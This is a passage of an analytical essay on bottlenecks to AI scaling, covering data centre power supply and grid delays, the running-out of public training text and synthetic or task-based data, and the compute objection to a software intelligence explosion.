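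A site that lacks any one of these has no usable power, so a live connection is close to a true threshold. Owners reduce its effect by opening large sites in stages. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey that the cloud company Nebius is filling. The first 25 megawatts started up in about October 2025. The builder had planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months but took ten or eleven.

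Before connecting a new site or power station, a grid operator has to work out how the connection would change power flows and whether the grid needs upgrades. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the median American power station waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years for data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market.

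The equipment is slow to arrive as well. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post and so only a rough guide, gives lead times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. A single component inside a large transformer can take three to five years, as Knuhtsen and colleagues report, and a new equipment factory takes two or three years to build. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. By September 2026 the main manufacturers had no free delivery slots before 2030, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*

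### How much power AI needs

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and that use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent. It projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. In November 2026 the agency raised that projection to 1,000 terawatt-hours, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

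The world's data centres use 485 terawatt-hours of energy a year, which is an average rate of 55 gigawatts. Their total capacity is 120 gigawatts, according to IEA figures in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. They draw only about half of their capacity on average, partly because owners install servers gradually and often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first.

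A single training run may need a large supply of electricity in one place. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Like Epoch's 2024 study, it starts with training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year, and allows for more efficient chips and longer runs. If, over a year, training compute grows 4.5-fold, chips become 40 per cent more efficient and runs become 15 per cent longer, power grows by a factor of 4.5/(1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8. The forecast uses a range of 2.2 to 2.9 for this annual factor.

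This is an estimate of demand. Epoch AI did not model supply limits in detail and considers it uncertain whether anyone could provide that much power by 2030, especially at the top of the range.

### How many projects are late?

The most widely quoted figures on delays come from Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. It listed 16 gigawatts of capacity worldwide as due in 2026, with roughly 12 in the United States. When it published the count, about 5 gigawatts were under construction. The other 11 had only been announced, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline forecast that 30 to 50 per cent of the capacity due in 2026 would not open by the end of that year.

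Delays were already common in 2025. Of 110 projects due that year, 26 per cent were late and the owners of another 10 per cent quietly changed the date, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). But a record of nearly 6 gigawatts still opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were delayed, the remaining 8 would still beat that record by a third. Capacity can therefore grow fast even when many projects are late, if developers announce much more than they can build.

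Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think Sightline's count is badly wrong. Using satellite images and local filings, they find that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. Their forecast for the capacity that big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 per cent over six months of headlines about delays.

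SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and outsiders cannot check most of the data behind them. Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree less than the headlines suggest, since both find that most of the doubtful projects have not started construction. One such project is Data City, a proposed 5-gigawatt campus whose first 300 megawatts were due in 2026. Satellite images show no work at the site. Sightline counts such a project as late, while SemiAnalysis never expected it to open on time.

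The same gap appears in the plans for 2027. Developers have announced 21.5 gigawatts for that year and are building about 6.3, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026).

### Why queues overstate demand

Suppose ten developers each want to build one 500-megawatt data centre. Each applies for a grid connection in five places and plans to build wherever the connection is ready first. The queues then contain 25 gigawatts of requests for 5 gigawatts of real demand. Longer queues give developers more reason to apply early and in many places, so the queues can keep growing even if demand for data centres stays flat.

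Applying for a grid connection costs far less than building a data centre. Texas now charges at least $100,000 to study a large connection, while a 500-megawatt data centre costs about $15 billion at Epoch AI's round figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. Landowners can also apply without a customer or financing, hoping to sell the site once it has a place in the queue.

In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for over 87 per cent of the requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of these as phantom data centres. That leaves roughly 45 gigawatts of plausible ones, which is still more than half of the record peak, so the shortage is real even though the requests overstate it.

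Grid operators can sort the queue by making applicants prove that they are serious. Speculative requests in Texas slowed after a new law required applicants to pay a study fee, show that they control the land, and promise to reduce power use when the grid needs it. Mytton reports in *AI's power problem* that Britain has gone further and paused new applications. A pause stops the queue from growing, but the operator still has to find out which existing applicants would build.

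### The argument from cost

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. Chips cost about ten times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). If chips cost 10 and power costs 1, tripling the price of power raises their combined cost from 11 to 13, or by 18 per cent. A company willing to spend 11 will often be willing to spend 13, particularly if the chips would otherwise sit idle.

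Epoch concludes that power shortages will delay American data centres by months, not years. It assumes that AI will need about 100 gigawatts in the United States by 2030, and looks for sources of that power.

| Source of power | Possible supply by 2030 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plants | about 80 GW | other customers want many of the turbines |
| New solar farms | about 40 GW | no output at night, and a lot of land |
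| Flexible use of the existing grid | 76 to 126 GW | nobody has tried it on this scale |

Flexible use is the least familiar of these. Utilities build a grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as hot afternoons when people run air conditioning, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. Epoch cites a study that found room for 76 gigawatts of data centres if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent. They would do this by using about a quarter less power, on average, for about 85 hours a year. Epoch warns that the study may be too optimistic.

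But the cost argument concerns what buyers will pay, and a higher price won't end a shortage if manufacturers cannot make more turbines. It will only determine who gets the existing ones. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that paying $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of gas generation would give turbine makers an extra sum equal to about 20 years of their current capital spending. They could expand production a great deal with that money if they believed the orders would last.

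AI companies can also outbid other users. They already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so there is little left to bid for, but data centres of every kind use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. Outbidding helps most with equipment that can be shipped anywhere. It helps much less with grid connections, because many operators serve applicants in order of arrival, and paying an operator more will not get a transmission line finished by next month.

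The best reply to Epoch is that on-site power has its own bottlenecks. A site without a grid connection has no backup when a generator fails, and its demand changes quickly. The IEA calculates that such a site therefore needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses. Because turbines are already scarce, the agency doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than a grid connection, and expects it to supply only about 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues predict that the American grid will run out of spare capacity in 2028, but they mean mostly "firm" capacity, which is available at all times, so their prediction does not rule out flexible use.

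### What builders did in 2025 and 2026

When SemiAnalysis reviewed the industry at the end of 2025, every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on grid power. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site generating equipment for AI, including about 20 gigawatts from the second quarter. A power plant for a 1-gigawatt site costs about $5 billion, so buyers are evidently paying to get power sooner, as Epoch had predicted.

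Because turbines were scarce, many of them also turned to large piston engines, which utilities seldom buy, and to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. OpenAI's 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, for a total of over 2.1 gigawatts. That is about one and a half times what the computers need, but the engines also have to power the cooling. Within a year, the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22. One of them, INNIO, plans to roughly triple its output to 10 gigawatts a year by 2030.

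As with the short reach of Edison's direct current, the shortage attracted people who could profit by relieving it, much as Besiroglu would expect.

However, only about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity will be running on its own power by the end of 2026. The 75 gigawatts of equipment on order is about three to five times what the IEA expects to be supplying data centres in 2030. Even if a third of it is backup, the other 50 gigawatts would far exceed the agency's range. Either the forecast is too low, or much of the equipment will arrive late or stand unused. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that builders had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects. Some buyers have ordered turbines without a site for them, and resell their delivery slots at a profit.

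On-site power systems must also handle rapid swings in demand that the grid normally smooths out. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop work together, so a data centre's demand can change by more than half of its capacity within a second. At xAI's first Colossus site, swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second risked wearing out the turbines, so the company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them. S&P Global (2026) reports batteries at other large sites too, as well as contracts for nearly 1.4 gigawatts of storage in Michigan to help power an Oracle data centre.

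The largest sites have kept growing despite these difficulties, though shortages may have slowed them. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, just above the lower rate in the forecast for training runs. The total capacity of the 93 specialised AI sites counted by the IEA rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years.

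### Permits and local opposition

Spending more helps least when governments refuse to permit data centres. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 American states had proposed moratoriums (temporary bans) on new data centres. Introl counts 54 local moratoriums that blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that these measures mostly affect places where nobody was about to build. In Maine, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity. This argument is good for 2026 but weaker for the end of the decade, because banning early-stage projects now removes some of the sites that could have opened in 2029.

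Developers can often move projects to places with looser permitting rules. xAI built its second Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi classed the turbines as temporary equipment, which let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

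Oracle has had much more trouble with Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico intended for OpenAI. The original plan had two gas plants, each just small enough on paper to avoid a stricter federal pollution review. The state's regulator objected that nobody could enforce limits set so close to the threshold, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 92 per cent less nitrogen oxide. The fuel cells still need gas, but the state refused to let the supply pipeline cross state land. The pipeline still had no approved route when its contractual opening date passed in August, and later that month the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the air-permit proceedings.

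Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. In June, SemiAnalysis predicted first power in 2029, but by September it expected gas to arrive in spring 2027 and the site to reach full power in mid-2028. Such a large change in three months is a reason for caution about SemiAnalysis's confidence elsewhere. It also shows how hard it is to predict a project's timing once courts and regulators are involved.

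### A ceiling, a delay or a higher price?

Power constraints have so far only raised costs and caused some delays for the largest companies. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models, enough to repay the cost of its power plant in about 20 days. This cannot be typical, because the world's roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 would then have earned $3 trillion a year, far more than the industry's revenue. But paying extra for faster power can be worthwhile even at much lower earnings. If a gigawatt earns $10 billion a year after running costs, spending an additional $5 billion is worthwhile when it lets the data centre open more than six months sooner.

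Smaller developers face something closer to a hard limit. Equipment makers commonly ask for 10 to 15 per cent of the price in advance to hold a place in the queue. A developer needs a loan to pay that deposit, the lender wants to see a contract with a customer, and the customer wants a credible opening date, which the developer cannot give until it has ordered the equipment. This standoff resembles the one between the ten factories and the railway. xAI avoided it by building its own plant. Others buy power from specialist companies such as VoltaGrid, which supply the generators and guarantee the output under long contracts.

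Other electricity customers may bear some of the cost of powering AI data centres. SemiAnalysis expects electricity bills for the 67 million people served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states, to be about 15 per cent higher in 2026 than before the AI boom. In Texas, which also has many data centres, prices have been roughly stable for three years. The IEA has not found a clear relationship between growth in data centres and electricity prices. The effect seems to depend on whether a new data centre uses spare capacity or requires new lines, and on who pays for any new lines.

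Power could still limit growth in total computing later in the decade. If the world's AI computing keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and its chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, the power it needs will grow about 1.9-fold a year. That would take it from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to just over 100 at the end of 2027 and about 190 at the end of 2028. The IEA expects data centres to add 120 gigawatts by 2030, about 90 of them for AI. At the current pace, AI's power demand would pass the IEA's 2030 level during 2028.

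Either growth in computing will slow within about two years, or builders will have to beat the IEA's forecast by a wide margin. The forecast also allows for shortages of memory and chip packaging, so power would not be the only cause of a slowdown. Scarcer power would also encourage designers to improve efficiency faster. Still, most of the evidence that buyers can get around the power shortage comes from a period when AI needed a few tens of gigawatts. A workaround that provides 3 gigawatts in a year helps much less when AI needs another 90.

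A slowdown of this kind would probably be gradual, since different sites are held up by different permits, pipelines and transformers. Even a huge training run may not need a single site large enough to power it. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and Epoch has sketched a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training this widely.

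### The United States and China

American power supply has been nearly flat for four decades, while China's has grown enormously. Epoch points out that inflation-adjusted US electricity prices have barely changed in twenty years, which suggests that supply stayed flat because Americans did not want much more power. The country's ability to build quickly was therefore largely untested until the AI boom. For this reason, Epoch disputes the conclusion many in the industry draw from this history, that China will win a race that depends on electricity. The United States still builds AI data centres faster than most other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site for Anthropic in Indiana.

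The United States and China have different bottlenecks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that his company is short of power rather than chips, according to the newsletter ruima. In China, the main difficulty is that Chinese chips do less computing per unit of energy. China is also short of good chips. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China 15 per cent. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of xAI's second Colossus site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

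An operator with plentiful electricity can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them and paying a larger power bill, but electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Extra power stations would therefore add little to China's AI computing today, while extra chips would add little at an American site that is still waiting for a transformer.

The IEA expects coal to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres by 2030, and gas about 60 per cent for American data centres, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. In August 2026, American developers had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. Most of those plants have not been built yet. If Chinese manufacturers made competitive chips in large numbers before the American plants opened, China's readier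 supply of power could let it use the chips sooner.

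## Data

AI companies can all train on the same web page, but they can't use the same chip or the same kilowatt of power at the same time. Copying data costs almost nothing, and training on it doesn't use it up, so companies don't queue for data as they do for electrical transformers. Paying more for existing text doesn't produce new text, however, and companies can all run short at about the same time because they have been drawing on the same public web.

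Data also varies in quality far more than chips or electricity do. A model generally learns more from a page of Wikipedia than from a page of YouTube comments. Extra computing can partly make up for missing data, but not for missing power.

### How much text a larger model needs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. The loss roughly follows

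loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because language is not fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion as compute grows, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text with the same compute. It scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam, against Gopher's 60.0.

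"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates that a training run of 1.27×10^26 operations should use 21.2 trillion tokens of text, and that a run about a hundred times as large, at 1.30×10^28 operations, should use about ten times as many, or 216.2 trillion.

The formula also gives the penalty for not having that text. In the table, α and β are rounded to 0.3, close to their fitted values, and the removable part of the loss (everything above E) starts at 1.

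| Training compute | Model size | Text | Removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.53 |

If the amount of text is fixed, the removable loss never falls below 0.50, however large the model. Increasing model size and text in balance reaches 0.50 with a hundred times the compute. Model size and text are therefore complements. When α and β are equal, the formula is a version of the constant-elasticity production function, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 0.77. Model size and text are much easier to substitute for each other than a chip and its power supply, for which σ is practically zero.

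Developers often use more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. The law minimizes loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller model trained on extra text is cheaper to run afterwards. Many newer models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements showing that sparse models need three to six times as much text per active parameter. It estimates that a sparse model trained with 4×10^27 operations in 2026 could need 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion under the original law.

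### When the public text runs out

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a forecast by researchers at Epoch AI and several universities that was revised in 2024. It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the revised version puts the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

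Much of this text is junk, so Villalobos and colleagues assume only 10 to 40 per cent of it is worth using after duplicates are removed. But a model can train on good text several times, so they multiply the stock by up to five. These adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, with some allowance for slower growth in compute, a single training run would use the whole stock of text in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. If developers trained smaller models on more text, this would happen about a year earlier.

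The published figures since then fit the trend. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the 2025 models Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout used 36 trillion and 40 trillion. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in early 2028. However, some of Qwen 3's tokens were synthetic (generated by other models), so human text use has probably grown more slowly than these totals. Many leading companies don't publish their dataset sizes. METR found no significant data bottleneck at Anthropic before late 2027, which is consistent with a bottleneck in 2028.

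Progress would continue after that date, because the next model could still train on everything the last one did, but the table suggests it would improve more slowly. The supply of text also grows in small increments, whereas a new power station adds a large amount of capacity at once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year and pretraining compute grows fourfold, which under the Chinchilla law would require twice as much text every year. That gap can slow progress gradually, but it gives no reason to expect a burst when the supply of text reaches a particular size.

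### Getting more from the same text

The easiest remedy is to repeat the text. *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments from 2023 in which training on a dataset about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much data. Further repetition still helped somewhat, up to about 15 passes.

Kim and colleagues looked for the limit by training models on only 200 million tokens with no cap on compute. With the usual methods, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the models worse, because they memorised the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values, about 30 times the usual setting, prevented this. Loss then kept falling as models grew, but by less and less. The fitted curve gives a loss of 3.51 at 0.6 billion parameters, 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and 3.43 for a model of infinite size.

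Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better, and three small models together beat the limit for a single large one. Kim and colleagues estimate that combining all these methods with unlimited computing could match the loss that the standard approach would reach with 5.17 times as much text. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) later reported a tenfold saving in data when training on 100 million tokens. Its models had 180 parameters for every token, whereas the Chinchilla law recommends one parameter for every 20 tokens.

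These small experiments show that a lot of extra computing can replace some text. Qwen 3's dataset is 180,000 times as large as the one Kim and colleagues used, and only their extrapolation suggests that the saving persists at larger scales. If it does, the effect on the largest models could be big, because ten times as much effective text would make a hundredfold increase in training compute worthwhile. A company with idle chips could then make a burst of progress. But a shortage of text seldom leaves chips idle, since companies can use them for experiments or to serve customers.

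Developers can also choose better text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At a fixed budget, the newest data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The data improved partly because later datasets drew on far more of the web, and partly because of better filters, such as programs that predict which pages will help a model most.

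The gains from the newest data and the newest methods overlapped. The yearly rate reported for the two together implies that using both was equivalent to about a 15-fold increase in compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

Filtering probably helps large models less than it helped the small models in the experiment, which used about two million times less compute than GPT-4. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large one has more capacity and needs far more text, so a strict filter leaves too little and the developer has to repeat what remains dozens of times. Most of the experiment's datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages. The supply of pages is finite, so developers cannot keep improving their data indefinitely by choosing better ones.

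### Making new data

Models can write text on a scale that would be extremely expensive to match with human writers. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

But a model that learns only from another model's text may not learn much that the other didn't know. Repeating the process can make the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic, so returns diminish and can turn negative. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* says that laboratories use synthetic text widely, but it did not test how far such text can enlarge a dataset without harming the model, which it calls a crucial question.

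Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds images equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and video equivalent to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the 400 trillion tokens of text would supply less than two more years of growth at the old rate, even if all the images and video taught a model as much as good text does. Private messages and social media posts might add another year and a half, but using them would seriously breach privacy, and no single company could obtain them all.

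Training on tasks with checkable answers is more promising because the check adds information. A model tries to solve a mathematics problem or fix a program, software tests the result, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. Developers can therefore use computing power to generate new training data instead of waiting for people to write it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way, by playing against itself.

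In early 2025 it was unclear how far this could go with language models. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a study that compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better when they had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable and created few new ones.

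That doubt looks weaker now. The pace of progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025, which would be surprising if the original model set a tight ceiling. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also attributes much of the past two years' progress to reinforcement learning, which trains models on the results of their own attempts. But neither source measures how much a given number of checkable tasks adds.

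### From scarce text to scarce tasks

The supply of useful tasks can run short even when computing is plentiful. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average grade carries about 0.01 bits, and if it always succeeds, the grade carries none. A developer needs a steady supply of new tasks that are hard but not too hard, because each improvement in the model makes some of the old ones useless.

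Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes AI laboratories paying doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers. Contractors also build close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon in which AI agents can practise. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two large suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each, mostly from AI laboratories. That was much less than the laboratories spent on computing, though he thinks it plausible that spending on data and computing was growing at a similar rate.

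Grading limits the supply further, because harder tasks need more accurate graders. Suppose a model solves 5 per cent of a set of difficult tasks, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 10 per cent of the wrong ones. For every 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the answers it rewards are wrong. If the model solved half the tasks, only about 9 per cent of them would be wrong.

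Software can check a proof or a program almost perfectly, but judging a legal strategy or a business plan takes an expert, and experts disagree. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The scarcity of grading plausibly explains part of that gap. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a lack of data could hold back the broad abilities that matter to the economy while AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms.

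The data shortage seems to be shifting to a different kind of data rather than ending. Money can relieve the new shortage more easily, because companies can commission more tasks but couldn't commission another internet's worth of data. The tasks also come in small units from many suppliers, so the supply should grow fairly smoothly. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow, and he saw the need to do so as a reason to expect advanced AI somewhat later. His view assumes that people will keep doing most of the work. If AI can write good tasks and grade them reliably, the supply could grow much faster.

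### Better data or better algorithms?

Millidge also argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Qwen 3, which does far better than Meta's older Llama 2 although the two have nearly the same design. Qwen 3 was trained on vast amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge bases his argument on his experience in the field and offers little measurement. To test this, he suggests training old and new designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* ran essentially this experiment at small scale, and its results support him.

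The opposing view is that newer algorithms get more out of the same data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper argues that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as enlarging the dataset. If so, better algorithms could keep making up for a lack of new text.

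The two views are hard to separate when researchers measure a dataset by its number of tokens, because a cleaner dataset of the same size then looks like an algorithm that learns more from each token. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data. The distinction matters for forecasts because filtering draws on a finite stock of text and a better learning method does not. The evidence favours Millidge on past training with web text, at least for small models. It is a much weaker guide to the future, when a shortage of text would give researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less of it.

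Progress in data could also speed up. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements came from steps that automated researchers could take, such as training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. Because this work can be checked, the people who improve data may benefit from AI sooner than most.

### When using AI produces data

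Ordinary work can also supply data, because people and machines leave records of what they do. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the output of each task adds to the data about it, whether people or machines do the work. More data makes machines better at the task, so workers help to train the machines that replace them once the machines are cheaper than people.

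A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of relevant data raised to a power, η, between 0 and 1. In the paper's main simulations η is 0.2, so doubling the data raises productivity by 15 per cent.

The model's most prominent threshold is σ = 1/η, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is at or below 1/η, machines eventually do practically everything. If it is higher, and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, investment concentrates on the tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation stops before it is complete. With η at 0.2, the threshold is 5, far above the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. The threshold separates two kinds of economy, and an economy doesn't cross it as data accumulates. If data from each task helps, directly or indirectly, with every other task, the threshold disappears and automation always becomes complete.

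A footnote describes something closer to a minimum-scale threshold. Machines may be useless at a task until they have a certain amount of data, which Farboodi and colleagues call a "cold start". With η at 0.2, doubling that initial hurdle means the task needs 32 times as much data. But total output doesn't jump when a task passes the threshold, because machine productivity starts from zero at that point and rises smoothly, and people keep doing the task until machines become cheaper. Farboodi and colleagues expect paid human labelling and better recording of work to get most tasks past the threshold.

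If software tasks produce data that mainly helps other software tasks, machines may take over software long before the rest of the economy. Farboodi and colleagues find that a stronger data loop within software can delay automation in other sectors by making machines too valuable in software to use elsewhere. Their equation implies that this happens only when σ is above 1. When tasks are complements, better software makes it worthwhile to move machines into the lagging tasks sooner.

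With a fixed stock of machines, the last stage of automation is very slow. At η = 0.2, it eventually takes 15 times as long to halve the share of tasks left to people as it took to reach that share. But if people invest part of their output in more machines, growth speeds up until output becomes infinite in finite time, even when tasks are complements.

The model comes closest to a feedback threshold in the output per machine needed for the stock of machines to grow. If machines do all the work, people save 20 per cent of output, and 10 per cent of machines wear out each year, the stock grows only when each unit of machinery produces more than 0.5 units of output a year. Above that level, the growing stock of machines produces more output and more data, and the data makes the machines more productive. Every economy in the model eventually passes this level, because data never wears out and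 machines keep improving as it accumulates.

That conclusion depends on the generous assumptions that productivity rises without limit as data accumulates, old records never go out of date, and every producer can use everyone else's data for free. But a hospital or law firm has good reasons not to share its files, and the law may forbid it. Farboodi and colleagues also do not fit the model to data on real automation, so the model does not predict when an acceleration would happen.

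## Whether AI research can outrun its supply of compute

AI can generate much of its own training data but cannot quickly build more chips. If AI systems took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed, software might improve faster and faster, or it might stall until more chips arrived. Forecasters call the first outcome a software intelligence explosion.

### The compute objection

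The argument against AI research outrunning its supply of compute is that research needs experiments, because nobody can reliably predict which ideas will improve a model. Experiments need compute, because most of them involve training models. Compute and thought are complements, so a laboratory with a million brilliant researchers and no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. Easy ideas also run out, so each further improvement takes more experiments. With fixed compute, progress would eventually slow even if the laboratory ran every experiment as efficiently as possible.

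Laboratories' use of compute supports the first two premises. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs, which produce the released models, took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, defined broadly to include any training that did not directly shape a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which revealed more about their spending when they went public. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they follow other companies' discoveries.

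These figures show that experiments are valuable at today's prices, but they provide little evidence about the third premise, because a laboratory that spends heavily on experiments might still be able to replace many of them with better thinking.

### A speed limit on research

Tom Davidson, a co-author of the network model discussed earlier, turns the third premise into a number in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He applies the constant-elasticity function to AI research, giving equal weight to thought and compute. If thought becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, the pace of software progress rises by a factor of at most

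2^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution in other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

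### Davidson's replies

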